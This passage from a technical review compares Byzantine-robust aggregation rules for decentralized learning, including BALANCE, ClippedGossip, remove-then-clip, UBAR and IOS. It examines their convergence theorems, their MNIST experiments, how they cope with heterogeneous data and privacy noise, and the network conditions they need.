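A real peer can't compute this radius because it can't identify the honest neighbours. He and colleagues suggest that the peer instead leave out the farthest neighbours, up to an assumed bound on the Byzantine weight, and set τ to the square root of the weighted sum of squared distances to the others. With a bound of 0.2, the peer in the example leaves out D and one copy of M, and τ is √(0.1 · (1 + 1 + 8)) = 1.

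In most of their MNIST experiments, however, they fixed τ at 1. They also tried values from 0.1 to 10 on a network of two groups of five honest peers, with one attacker in each group. Accuracy was similar for all of these values, and the substitute also worked well.

### Remove-then-clip

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, Yang and Ghaderi (2024) object that the clipping radius in ClippedGossip's proof requires knowing which peers are honest. Their rule needs only an upper bound on the Byzantine weight.

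1. The peer removes the farthest model, then the next farthest, and so on, stopping before the removed weight exceeds the bound.
2. It computes a radius from the remaining models with the formula τ = √(S/δ), where S now covers those models and δ is the assumed bound.
3. It clips the remaining models to that radius and gives the weight of the removed ones to its own model.

If the bound is correct, removing attackers' models alone cannot use up the weight the peer may remove. So an attacker's model can survive the removal only if some honest model is at least as far from the peer's own. The distances between honest peers' models therefore limit what a surviving attacker can do. Blanchard and colleagues used a similar argument for Krum.

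In the example, with a bound of 0.2, the peer removes D and one copy of M. The remaining models give a radius of √(1/0.2) = 2.24, so the other copy of M gets a score of 0.79. This score uses the ordinary distance, as in ClippedGossip. Yang and Ghaderi's printed clipping formula divides by the squared distance, which doesn't match their description of moving models onto a sphere of radius τ.

If a peer has no good estimate of the bound, the suggested approach is to start low, train for a while, and raise the bound whenever training fails to converge or accuracy is too low. This takes extra training time and requires the peer to know what accuracy to expect.

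The table compares the rules on the six models, with α = 0.5 and equal mixing weights.

| Rule | Honest D's share of the new model | Colluders' share | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 20% | (10.50, 1.00) |
| UBAR's first stage, keeping three | 0 | 17% | (10.50, 0.50) |
| BALANCE, first round | 0 | 25% | (10.63, 0.63) |
| BALANCE with the last round's radius | 0 | 0 | (10.25, 0.25) |
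| ClippedGossip, τ = 1 | 2% | 7% | (10.24, 0.34) |
| Remove-then-clip | 0 | 8% | (10.26, 0.26) |

Apart from plain averaging, only ClippedGossip keeps anything from D. BALANCE is the only one of the four rules that can exclude the colluders without an estimate of their number, but only when its radius happens to fall between the honest models and theirs.

### What BALANCE's theorems guarantee

Fang and colleagues prove two theorems about BALANCE. One covers strongly convex problems, whose error function is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The other covers non-convex problems, which include neural networks. It bounds how steep the error function still is at the peer's model, averaged over T rounds:

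average of ‖gradient‖² ≤ 2(F₀ − F*)/(ηT) + 4Lησ² + 4gρψ(1 − α)/η

F₀ is the starting error and F* is the error at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The learning rate η sets the size of a training step, L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and σ² limits the noise in the gradients. An honest peer's gradient has length at most ρ, and its model has length at most ψ. The first term vanishes as training continues and a smaller learning rate shrinks the second, but the third remains however long the peers train.

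This leftover term comes from the mixing step. Every model the peer accepts lies within gψ of its own, so mixing moves the peer's model by at most (1 − α)gψ. The proof assumes that this movement goes in the worst possible direction in every round, and compares the harm with the progress from one training step. That progress is proportional to η, so the leftover term has η in the denominator.

This argument does not distinguish honest neighbours from malicious ones. The bound is the same whether none or all of the accepted models come from attackers, and the leftover term remains even if there are no attackers. Fang and colleagues conclude that Byzantine attacks don't slow convergence. This is true of the first term, but only because the third already allows for the worst effect any accepted model could have.

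The theorems also assume that every peer's data come from the same distribution, so each peer's gradient is, on average, the gradient of the overall error. A peer could then reach a good model alone. Setting α = 1 removes the leftover term, so the guarantee is strongest for a peer that ignores its neighbours. The theorems do not capture the benefit of cooperation for the MNIST peers, whose data differed and who did much worse when they trained alone.

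With the MNIST settings g = 0.3, α = 0.5 and η = 0.0003, the leftover term equals 2000ρψ. The theorem already assumes that the gradient is never longer than ρ, so its squared length is at most ρ² even before training. The bound adds information only if 2000ρψ is less than ρ², which requires ρ to exceed 2000ψ.

The theorem's other conditions make that practically impossible. They require η to be at most 1/(4L), so L can be at most about 833. If some stationary point has a norm of at most ψ, it is within 2ψ of any honest model, and the gradient at that model is at most 833 · 2ψ, or about 1,667ψ. At these settings, the theorem guarantees nothing beyond its own assumptions. Accounting for the shrinking radius in the proof would lower 2,000 to about 1,260, which would help only if gradients were near their largest possible size.

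For strongly convex problems, the corresponding leftover term in the bound on the final error is 2gρψ(1 − α)/(μη), where μ measures how sharply the loss function curves. This term has the same origin and also doesn't depend on the number of attackers.

### What ClippedGossip's theorem guarantees

He and colleagues prove a theorem for non-convex problems that allows the peers' data to differ. It makes these assumptions.

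- The honest peers form a connected graph once the Byzantine peers are gone, and their mixing weights meet the usual conditions for gossip averaging.
- The noise in each peer's gradient has a variance of at most σ².
- The honest peers' gradients differ from their average by at most ζ² in mean square, so ζ measures how heterogeneous the data are.
- The gradient changes at a limited rate.
- The largest Byzantine weight of any honest peer, δ, is at most of the order of γ², where γ is the spectral gap of the honest peers' graph.

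Peers also train with momentum, which means that they follow a running average of their recent gradients instead of the latest one. This reduces random noise. With the clipping radius from the proof, the average squared gradient at the honest peers' average model then falls, up to a constant factor, to

δζ²/γ² + ε

The number ε can be as small as desired if the peers train long enough. The honest peers' models also converge towards one another, so the result for their average applies to each model.

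This leftover term is zero without attackers (δ = 0) and grows with their weight, as a measure of attack damage should. It is also zero when the peers' data are identically distributed (ζ = 0), whereas BALANCE's leftover term remains then. The result also covers the conditions under which peers can gain the most from cooperating.

The main weakness is the radius, τ. A peer could set the τ that the theorem requires only if it knew which neighbours were honest, so the theorem doesn't cover the fixed value of 1 that He and colleagues mostly used in their MNIST experiments. They describe their practical substitute as slightly smaller than the proof requires, which would restrain attackers but slow convergence. In the six-model example it is much smaller, 1 instead of 3.67.

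Yang and Ghaderi prove a leftover term of the same order, δζ²/γ², for remove-then-clip. Their bound on the error of a single mixing step is looser than ClippedGossip's because it depends on the farthest honest neighbour instead of a weighted sum over all of them. For the six models, their bound on the squared error is 50, compared with 2.16 for ClippedGossip with the radius from its proof. The actual squared errors are 0.14 for remove-then-clip and 0.23 for ClippedGossip, so both bounds are very cautious, and remove-then-clip does slightly better in this case despite its looser bound.

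### BALANCE's main experiment

The experimental evidence for BALANCE is much stronger than its theorems. Fang and colleagues tested BALANCE and plain averaging on the same MNIST network, with heterogeneous data and 4 malicious peers out of 20. The peers trained a small neural network for 2,000 rounds. Fang and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times and averaged the results.

The table shows the worst test error among honest peers. In the noisy-image attack, malicious peers train on images whose pixels they replaced with strong random noise. The Krum attack uses models crafted so that Krum would select them. The trim attack uses models crafted to shift the neighbours' aggregate far from where it would otherwise be.

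| Attack | Plain averaging | UBAR | Clipping baseline | BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| False labels | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noisy images | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Random models | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Krum attack | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Trim attack | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Scaled-up backdoor | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

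BALANCE kept the worst error at 0.10 or 0.11 throughout, so honest peers retained nearly all the benefit of sharing models. The backdoor's success rate was 0.01, compared with 1.00 under plain averaging. UBAR failed only against the noisy images, but its error was higher even without an attack. Fang and colleagues had also given UBAR the true proportion of malicious neighbours, which BALANCE didn't need.

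The result also held on three real datasets other than MNIST, which contain clothing images, smartphone motion data and photographs of faces. On these, the attacks raised BALANCE's worst error by at most 0.02. Fang and colleagues also ran a linear regression on synthetic data, the experiment that comes closest to the assumptions of their theorem for strongly convex losses. BALANCE's worst squared error there was 0.36 with or without an attack, while plain averaging's exceeded 100 under two of the attacks.

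None of the attacks in the table takes BALANCE's radius into account, so the table mainly shows that the rule can stop models that lie far away or push in a harmful direction without adjusting to the radius. Fang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack tailored to BALANCE.

A peer accepts malicious models if g is too large, and rejects honest ones if κ is so large that the radius shrinks too quickly. A robust rule also lets peers rely more on their neighbours. When the attackers sent random models, the worst error under BALANCE was 0.05 at α = 0.1 and 0.10 at α = 0.9.

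Shrinking the radius seems to matter little in these tests. With a constant radius, the worst error under the attacks in the table was between 0.11 and 0.12. Another variant kept the limit set by g and also rejected models farther away than the median neighbour. Its worst error reached 0.18, which Fang and colleagues attribute to rejecting too many honest models.

To explain why a constant radius does so well, they point out that late attacks do less harm. They tested this on a different defence, which takes the median of each parameter across the received models. The trim attack raised that defence's worst error to 0.55 when run only in the first half of training and to 0.38 when run only in the second half. If the same holds for BALANCE, its radius is widest early in training, when attacks do the most harm.

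### The clipping rule in that comparison

The clipping baseline in the table failed completely against two attacks. Fang and colleagues call it SCCLIP (self-centered clipping) and cite the paper by He and colleagues, but the two papers describe different rules.

In ClippedGossip, by He and colleagues, a peer clips the difference between each received model and its own. Fang and colleagues write that a peer clips each received model so that its norm is no larger than that of the peer's own model. This limits a model's length but not its direction. Suppose both colluders in the example send (−10, 0), which is as long as O but points the opposite way. The norm limit leaves both models unchanged, and together they move the peer by 4, compared with 0.2 under ClippedGossip with τ = 1.

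The results fit the norm limit. The baseline stopped random models and the scaled-up backdoor, which both tend to have very large norms. It had the same error as plain averaging under the Krum and trim attacks, and also under the dissensus attack, in which malicious peers push each honest peer away from its honest neighbours. Under the dissensus attack, both methods had a worst error of 0.91, compared with 0.10 for BALANCE.

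Fang and colleagues may still have run the right rule. Their description may be loose, and ClippedGossip with a very large τ could produce a similar pattern. They don't report τ, and its value matters a great deal at their learning rate of η = 0.0003. If two of a peer's ten neighbours are malicious and α = 0.5, the Byzantine weight is 0.1, so τ = 1 lets attackers push the peer by 0.1 in every round. A single training step would need a gradient of length 333 to undo that. He and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 in their MNIST experiments, which makes each step about 33 times as large for the same gradient.

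Clipping did better in other tests. He and colleagues tried ClippedGossip on two small networks with nine or ten honest peers, two attackers and heterogeneous MNIST data. It did consistently well against all the attacks they tried. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the models, came second.

Yang and Ghaderi, who describe ClippedGossip correctly, found it weaker than their own rule, remove-then-clip. They sorted the MNIST images by digit before dividing them among 30 peers, so each peer saw mostly one digit. With five malicious peers and a neural network, remove-then-clip improved accuracy over ClippedGossip by 5 to 13 per cent, depending on the attack. With ten malicious peers, the gain ranged from 4 to 35 per cent and was largest under the dissensus attack. They don't state which radius they gave ClippedGossip, and they didn't test BALANCE. The failure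 of the clipping baseline is therefore weak evidence that BALANCE is better than ClippedGossip.

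## When honest peers' models differ

All the rules that measure distance from a peer's own model give a neighbour less influence the farther away the neighbour's model is. This works only if honest models are close together. Honest models can be far apart because peers hold different data, train longer between exchanges, start from different models or add noise for privacy, and the receiving peer cannot tell the cause from the distance alone.

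### What pushes honest models apart

Suppose two peers train one-parameter models with squared error. The best value is 0 for one peer's data and 10 for the other's, and each training step moves a model a tenth of the remaining distance to its own best value. If both start from the same value, their models are 1 apart after one step, 6.5 apart after ten and 9.6 apart after thirty. The longer peers train between exchanges, the more their models differ.

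If both peers then mix with α = 0.5, they arrive at the same average, and the next round of training reopens the gap, which stays the same size unless the learning rate falls. BALANCE's radius, however, shrinks in every round. Suppose both peers start at 5 and exchange models after every step, so that their local models are 4.5 and 5.5 before each exchange. With the default settings, the peer at 4.5 has a starting radius of 1.35, which falls below the gap of 1 after 30 per cent of the rounds. It then rejects its neighbour and drifts towards 0. One round later the gap is 1.45 and the other peer's radius is 1.22, so that peer rejects too. From then on each trains alone, and they end near 0 and 10. Real training steps are usually much smaller, but the example shows that a rejection can widen the gap and so lead to further rejections.

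The theorem for ClippedGossip puts a limit on how far apart honest models can be. After T rounds, with a suitably chosen learning rate, their average squared distance from their mean is at most of the order of

ζ²/(γ²(T + 1))

where ζ again measures how much the peers' gradients differ and γ is the spectral gap of the honest peers' graph. Doubling ζ therefore quadruples the bound, and so does halving γ. Honest models resemble one another largely because mixing keeps pulling them together, so a sparse graph weakens the first premise even if the data stay the same.

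Missed exchanges have a similar effect. Fang and colleagues gave each peer a 20 per cent chance of dropping out of any round. A peer that dropped out trained alone and could rejoin in the next round. With no attackers, dropouts raised the worst error of the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging, from 0.11 to 0.27. BALANCE's worst error rose only from 0.10 to 0.11. Dropouts also leave peers with fewer models to average, so drift may not explain the whole increase.

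Different starting models cause another difficulty, because networks with different parameters can compute the same thing. For example, a small network might have two hidden neurons, one with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, the other with 2 and 5. Swapping the neurons changes the parameter list from (1, 3, 2, 5) to (2, 5, 1, 3) but leaves every prediction the same. The two lists are 3.16 apart, which is 51 per cent of their norm, so BALANCE would reject a network that makes identical predictions. *Trust-free Personalized Decentralized Learning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges this problem and uses the usual remedy of starting all peers from the same model so that their parameters stay roughly aligned.

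When Fang and colleagues gave peers different starting models, BALANCE's worst error stayed at 0.10 or 0.11. The starting models were probably closer together than independent random draws would be. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so two with the same norm are about 141 per cent of that norm apart. BALANCE's starting radius is 30 per cent of the norm, so peers with such models would have rejected everyone, trained alone and done much worse.

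### What a rejected neighbour is worth

In the two-peer example, the squared error averaged over both peers' data is 25 at the midpoint and 50 at either peer's best value. Training alone therefore adds 25 to the error. If the peers' best values were only 2 apart, it would add 1. The neighbour whose model is farthest away can be the most useful to a peer, because it has data that the peer lacks.

A wide radius admits an honest neighbour whose model is far away, but also any attacker at the same distance, while a narrow radius excludes both. Comparing a rule's error with that of training alone shows whether the rule is too strict. In the main MNIST test, the error was 0.29 for training alone and 0.10 for plain averaging. Without attackers, UBAR had an error of 0.14, keeping about four fifths of the gain from collaboration, and BALANCE had an error of 0.10, keeping all of it.

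Fang and colleagues found that BALANCE's worst error under attack grew large when the acceptance factor g or the decay rate κ was too high. At κ = 5, the final radius would be 0.2 per cent of the model's norm, so even an honest neighbour's model would have to be almost identical to the peer's own to pass. The right values depend on how far apart honest models are, which a peer can't know before training starts.

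### Two groups joined by one link

He and colleagues designed an experiment in which robust rules fail without any attacker. They divided 20 honest peers into two cliques of ten, with every peer linked to all the others in its clique, and joined the cliques by a single link. One clique trained on the digits 0 to 4 and the other on 5 to 9. The researchers compare this network to continents that have dense internal networks and are connected by an undersea cable.

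After 900 rounds, the first clique's average model had reached only 50 per cent accuracy with the geometric median, the trimmed mean and UBAR. A model that recognises only its own clique's five digits would get the same score. ClippedGossip did as well as plain averaging, which is the ideal when everyone is honest. When both cliques had all ten digits, every rule did well, because each clique could learn all the digits from its own data.

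The difference arises at the peer on the end of the link, which has nine neighbours in its own clique and one outside. Suppose its model and its nine clique-mates' models are at 0, the outsider's is at 10, and all 11 have equal weight. Plain averaging moves the peer to 0.91. The geometric median and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end both leave it at 0. ClippedGossip with τ = 1 moves it only to 0.09, but the peer can move again in each round and pass on what it gains to its clique.

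UBAR failed even though He and colleagues set it to treat 99 per cent of neighbours as honest. With ten neighbours, that is 9.9, which would round down to nine, so UBAR would drop one neighbour, the outsider. UBAR's second stage keeps only models that do at least as well as the peer's own on a sample of the peer's data. Even if the outsider survived the ranking by distance, it would probably fail this second stage, because a model trained on 5 to 9 does badly on 0 to 4.

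He and colleagues then tried two remedies:

- **An extra link.** A second, random link between the cliques raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286, and both plain averaging and ClippedGossip learned faster. The other three rules stayed at 50 per cent. A second link usually joins a different pair of peers, so each of them still sees one outsider among nine clique-mates.
- **Bucketing.** Each peer randomly sorted the received models into pairs, averaged each pair and applied its rule to the averages. This lifted the trimmed mean above 50 per cent, though it remained behind ClippedGossip. The geometric median gained 1 per cent and UBAR almost nothing. Pairing the outsider with a clique-mate moves it from 10 to 5 in the example, but it is still outnumbered.

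With both remedies together, all the rules exceeded 50 per cent. But someone has to arrange the extra link, and bucketing blends any malicious model with an honest one, which makes the malicious model harder to spot.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment on the same graph, both cliques had data from the same distribution. Under the geometric median and the trimmed mean, the average model within each clique was over 80 per cent accurate, but the average of all 20 models was less than 30 per cent accurate. The cliques had learned different solutions to the same problem, and averaging two accurate networks can produce an inaccurate one. Similar data therefore don't guarantee similar models if the aggregation rule blocks exchange between groups.

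ClippedGossip's success in the test without attackers is limited evidence. The clipping radius from its proof, √(S/δ), is infinite when there are no attackers, so in theory nothing needs clipping. The fixed radius of 1 used in the test may rarely have clipped anything either, if the cliques' models stayed within that distance. A separate test included two attackers, neither next to the link between the groups. The geometric median and trimmed mean again discarded what came over the link, and ClippedGossip was the only robust rule that brought the groups into agreement.

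### Three digits per peer

Fang and colleagues also ran a harsher version of their MNIST test, in which each peer had images of only three digits. One peer might have only 0, 1 and 2, and another only 3, 4 and 5. A peer that has seen only three digits can correctly classify at most about 30 per cent of the test images, so its error when training alone would be about 0.70. The 0.29 error for training alone doesn't apply here because it comes from the milder split, in which peers had a few examples of every digit.

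The table gives the worst error among honest peers, except that the 0.70 follows from this calculation.

| Rule | Mostly one digit, no attack | Three digits, no attack | Three digits, most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 0.29 | about 0.70 | about 0.70 |
| Plain averaging | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Median of each parameter | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
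| UBAR | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| BALANCE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Without attackers, UBAR, Krum and the median still beat training alone, but they lose much of what plain averaging achieves. Distance only partly explains this for UBAR. A peer that has trained on three digits does very well on them, so few neighbours can match it in UBAR's second stage. If none does, the peer uses only the neighbour with the lowest error on its sample, which probably has similar data.

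Heterogeneous data also make attacks more effective. The trim attack raised the worst error under the median to 0.32 when half of each peer's examples came from one digit, and to 0.63 when 80 per cent did. When honest peers' values for a parameter are more spread out, an attacker can shift the median farther without leaving the honest range.

BALANCE's advantage comes partly from defining closeness by a radius. Unlike Krum and UBAR, it accepts every model within that radius. Without attackers, its error equals that of plain averaging on both splits, as expected if it accepted almost every honest model.

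The honest models in these tests seem to have been very close together. On the milder split, Fang and colleagues report an average squared distance of 0.01 between honest peers' final models and their mean, so a typical model was 0.1 from the mean. Common ways of initialising a network of this size give it a norm of roughly 8 to 16. If training didn't change the norm much, the final acceptance radius was between about 0.9 and 1.8, which is roughly ten times that typical distance or more. The learning rate of 0.0003 helps explain why the models were so close, since one training step could hardly move a model before the next exchange.

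BALANCE's results are therefore good evidence that it works when peers' data differ greatly but their models stay close. They are weaker evidence that it works for peers that train for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The large radius also lets attackers send models that are much further away than those of honest peers.

### Noise added for privacy

Peers can add random noise to their models before sending them, to stop neighbours from reconstructing their training data. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) studies how this noise affects robust rules. In its method, a peer limits the gradient of each example to a length of at most 1, takes a training step, and adds independent Gaussian noise to every parameter. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much the messages can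 reveal about any single training example.

Noise adds to distances in a predictable way. If each of the d parameters receives noise with standard deviation σ, then on average

squared distance between two noisy models = squared distance without noise + 2dσ²

The effect grows with the size of the model. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier with about 7,850 parameters on MNIST and set σ to 0.2 times the learning rate η. Noise alone then puts two otherwise identical models about 25η apart. That is more than 12 times the difference one round of training could produce, which is at most 2η because no averaged gradient is longer than 1.

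The noise that honest peers add also helps attackers hide, since nobody can force attackers to add it. An attacker that starts from an honest model without noise can add a harmful shift of about 18η and still be no farther away, on average, than an honest neighbour. Honest noise largely cancels out when peers average their models because it points in a new random direction each time, whereas a deliberate shift can point the same way in every round.

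In the main experiment, ten honest peers each had data for one digit, two peers were Byzantine, and training lasted 50,000 rounds. Without attackers, the noise did little harm. Under the strongest attacks, trimmed mean and ClippedGossip were unstable without noise and failed with it. In one of these attacks, the Byzantine peers sent the negative of the average of the honest neighbours' models. Raising the noise level improved privacy but lowered accuracy under attack.

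A rule called IOS, short for iterative outlier scissor, performed well under these attacks with and without noise. It works as follows.

1. The peer starts with a trusted set that contains its own model and all the received ones.
2. It computes the set's average and discards the received model farthest from it.
3. It repeats the second step until it has discarded as many models as it assumes are malicious, then averages the rest.

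Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each rule imitates an ordinary weighted average of the honest models. Their bound on the final error is, up to constant factors and apart from the error that shortening the gradients introduces,

(ρ² + χ²)(φ² + C²)

Here C is the noise level as a multiple of the learning rate, and φ is the maximum length of a gradient after shortening. ρ limits how far the rule's output can stray from the weighted average, relative to the spread of the honest models, and χ² measures how unequally the rule distributes influence among honest peers. The noise thus multiplies a rule's existing flaws. For the main experiment, the upper bounds on ρ² + χ² are 0.11 for IOS, 2.06 for the trimmed mean and 2.77 for ClippedGossip. These bounds fit the results.

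However, the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the experiment, because with ten honest peers it requires ρ below 0.04, and the proven limit for IOS is 0.33. Ye and colleagues also tuned each rule's settings for the best result, including how many models IOS discards. A peer that overestimated this number would discard honest neighbours with unusual data, as UBAR does.

Palanciyan's (2025) master's thesis, *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*, reaches a similar conclusion about detectors that flag suspicious peers. Stronger privacy often led to more false alarms about honest peers and more missed attackers. Masking updates and adding noise both tended to hide the statistics that the detectors rely on.

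### Keeping distant honest neighbours

One option is to base the radius on the distances a peer observes. This helps when all honest distances grow together, for instance because everyone adds noise. It helps less with a single unusual neighbour, because the other neighbours' distances determine the radius. Suppose the nine clique-mates in the earlier example are each at distance 1 from the linking peer and the outsider is at distance 10. With an assumed Byzantine weight of 0.1, ClippedGossip's practical rule excludes the outsider from the calculation and gives a radius of 0.90.

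The variant of BALANCE that rejects models farther away than the median neighbour is stricter still. With ten neighbours at different distances, it accepts at most five, even if all ten are honest. Fang and colleagues found that the variant did no harm when there were no attackers but weakened the defence under attack.

Clipping avoids the all-or-nothing decision. Even with a radius of 0.90, the outsider pulls the linking peer by about 0.08 per round. But an attacker at the same distance would pull just as hard, because clipping limits the influence of distant models without distinguishing honest ones from malicious ones. This works well when attackers hold little of the mixing weight and honest outsiders have valuable data, but the failures with privacy noise show that it can also fail.

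A more radical response is to stop aiming for a common model. In Li and colleagues' TPFed system, each peer keeps a model suited to its own data and learns from other peers' predictions instead of their parameters. Each peer publishes a short code for its model on a blockchain, along with rankings of the partners it has tried. Similar models tend to have similar codes. A peer mostly picks partners with good rankings and codes similar to its own, but it also picks a few at random so that newcomers get a chance.

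The peer then sends its partners inputs from a public dataset and receives their models' outputs. It trains its own model to fit both its private data and a weighted average of those outputs. The public data have known answers, so the peer can also check each partner's accuracy and give less weight to the inaccurate ones. Comparing outputs avoids the swapped-neuron problem, since the two networks in the earlier example would give identical outputs. The codes still depend on parameters, so a useful partner may look too distant to be chosen. Li and colleagues accept this on the grounds that a peer can find enough other partners.

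Whether such a system solves the problem depends on which digits a peer will have to recognise. If a peer in the first clique only needs to recognise 0 to 4, it loses little by choosing partners with the same digits. If it also needs to recognise 5 to 9, preferring similar partners steers it away from the peers it could learn those digits from.

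## How many honest neighbours the defence needs

Even when honest models lie close together, a peer benefits only if enough of them reach it. Papers on robust learning often call this second premise an honest majority, but in a peer-to-peer network the phrase can stand for four different conditions:

- More than half of all peers in the network are honest.
- More than half of each honest peer's neighbours are honest.
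- No honest peer gives its Byzantine neighbours more than some share of its mixing weight. That share is the Byzantine weight δ.
- The honest peers form a connected graph of their own, so that information can pass between any two of them without going through a Byzantine peer.

A network can meet some of these conditions and badly fail the others.

### When 10 per cent is a majority

Suppose 20 peers form a ring, numbered 1 to 20, with one extra link between peers 2 and 12. Peers 1 and 3 are Byzantine. The network is 90 per cent honest, but two of peer 2's three neighbours are Byzantine. Peers 4 and 20 each have one honest and one Byzantine neighbour, so they lack an honest majority too. The other 15 honest peers have no Byzantine neighbours. The honest peers still form a connected graph, but only because the extra link gives peer 2 an honest neighbour.

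Several rules stop working at peer 2, where two of the three neighbours are attackers. If the attackers send the same model, the median of the three received models is theirs. The trimmed mean can't discard two values from each end of a list of three. Krum needs at least seven models to tolerate two attackers. UBAR can still run, but if peer 2 correctly assumes that a third of its neighbours are honest, it keeps only the model nearest to its own, and the attackers can make sure that model is one of theirs.

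He et al. conclude that the Byzantine share of all peers is irrelevant in a peer-to-peer network. A single attacker linked to everyone can send each peer a different message, and many attackers have little effect if honest peers give them little weight. The attackers' share of all peers equals their share of the weight only when every peer is linked to every other and all weights are equal, which is also the case with a server.

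Fang and colleagues also found that attacks generally did more damage when links between malicious and honest peers made up a larger share of all links. They kept the number of malicious peers at 4 out of 20 and changed the graph so that this share was 16, 22 or 32 per cent.

The rules also differ in what a peer has to know about its neighbours.

| Rule | What the peer must know | Honest influence it needs |
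|---|---|---|
| Krum | Number of Byzantine neighbours, f | At least 2f + 3 received models |
| Trimmed mean | Number of Byzantine neighbours | Honest majority in every neighbourhood, and a densely connected honest graph |
| Median of each parameter | Nothing | Honest majority in every neighbourhood |
| UBAR | Share of honest neighbours | At least one honest neighbour |
| ClippedGossip | In theory, which neighbours are honest; in practice, a bound on δ or a fixed radius | Connected honest graph and a small δ |
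| BALANCE | Nothing | Connected honest graph |

In practice, a peer has to guess the number or share of Byzantine neighbours, and guessing too low or too high harms learning. If a peer with ten neighbours trims two values from each end and three attackers send enormous values, one of those remains and ruins the average. If the peer trims four from each end to be safe, it keeps only the middle two values and loses most of what it could learn from honest neighbours with unusual data.

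The trimmed mean needs dense connections, which is a strong requirement. According to He and colleagues, earlier proofs for such rules assume that the honest graph stays connected no matter which further links are removed, as long as they don't outnumber the Byzantine peers. In the 20-peer example, removing any one link between honest peers splits the graph.

### Why ClippedGossip needs δ of the order of γ²

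The Byzantine weight of honest peer i is

δᵢ = Σ Wᵢⱼ, summed over its Byzantine neighbours j

and δ without an index is the largest such value in the network. To find the spectral gap γ of the honest graph, He and colleagues delete the Byzantine peers and add the weight they held to each honest peer's own model. What remains is ordinary gossip averaging among honest peers, and γ says how fast it works. So δ measures how much influence the attackers have, and γ how well the honest peers can correct for it.

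A common rule sets each link's weight to 1 divided by (1 + the larger of its two peers' neighbour counts). Under this rule, peer 2 in the 20-peer example gives each attacker a quarter of its weight, so δ is 0.5. The honest graph is nearly a long chain, and its γ is about 0.01.

The guarantee for ClippedGossip compares two effects in each round. Let ρ be the typical distance of honest models from their average. Mixing among honest peers reduces this distance by at least γρ. With the clipping radius from the proof, τ = √(S/δ), the attackers can push a peer by at most δτ, which is

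δ · √(S/δ) = √(δS)

Since S sums squared distances between honest models, it is of the order of ρ², and the push is of the order of √δ · ρ. He and colleagues prove that after one round the typical distance from the old average is at most

(1 − γ + c√δ) · ρ

for some constant c. The honest peers are sure to get closer only if c√δ is less than γ, which means that δ must be less than γ²/c².

Because γ is squared, poor connections sharply reduce the Byzantine weight the network can tolerate. In the experiment with two cliques, adding a second link between them nearly doubled γ, and by this formula the network could then tolerate about 3.4 times as much Byzantine weight. Giving neighbours less weight does not have the same benefit. If all peers halve that weight, δ and γ both halve, so the ratio δ/γ², which governs the guarantee, doubles. Attackers do less harm per round, but honest peers need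 more rounds to correct it.

In He and colleagues' simulations of averaging under attack, ClippedGossip's error grew almost in proportion to δ/γ², and neither δ nor γ alone explained it. The median and the trimmed mean had large errors even when δ was small and γ was large.

He and colleagues also point out that their guarantee can hold even where some honest peers have mostly Byzantine neighbours, because δ measures the weight of those neighbours rather than their number. But their weight must then be very small. The two small networks on which ClippedGossip did well under attack had spectral gaps of 0.084 and 0.131, so γ² was 0.007 and 0.017. A peer that weights itself and its neighbours equally would need nearly 60 neighbours to keep a single Byzantine neighbour's weight below 0.017, and these networks had only 12 and 11 peers. Unless the constant in the theorem is unusually large, the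 good results come from conditions that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Two worlds that look the same

No rule can entirely remove the dependence on the graph. He et al. prove this with two cliques of honest peers, A and B, joined by one link. A single Byzantine peer has one link to each clique. Every honest peer holds a number, and the goal is to compute the average of these numbers. All peers in A hold 0.

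In the first world, all peers in B also hold 0, so the true average is 0. The Byzantine peer behaves towards A as if it belonged to another clique, in which every peer holds 1.

In the second world, all peers in B hold 1, so the true average is 0.5. The Byzantine peer now behaves towards A as if it belonged to a clique whose peers all hold 0.

In both worlds, A has one link to a group that seems to hold 0 and another to a group that seems to hold 1. A can't observe any difference between the worlds, so any rule gives A the same answer in both. An answer of 0.25 is wrong by 0.25 in each world, and any other answer is further off in at least one of them. More rounds of communication don't help, because the attacker can keep up the imitation throughout training.

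A rule that measures distance from a peer's own model accepts the group that agrees with A. That is correct in the first world, but in the second it excludes all of B and accepts the attacker.

With ten peers in each clique, the attacker is 1 peer out of 21 and holds 2 of the 93 links. With 100 in each, it holds 2 of 9,903 links. The honest peers have an overwhelming majority in the network and in every neighbourhood, and their graph is connected. But they lack a second honest link between the cliques that could outvote the false one.

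The proof assumes that A cannot check who is behind a message. If all peers knew the full list of participants and each signed its messages, A could ask B for signed values and ignore invented peers. He and colleagues consider this impractical for general networks, since every peer would need an identity known to all the others and communication would grow with the square of the number of peers.

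### The breakdown point of robust gossip

The two-worlds argument shows that no defence can work on some networks. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) ask how many Byzantine neighbours a network can tolerate in general. They require only that, under a given rule, communicating brings the honest peers' models closer, in average squared distance, to the average of their starting models, whatever those starting models are. Peers that ignore everyone get no closer, so a rule that fails this test cannot guarantee an improvement over not communicating.

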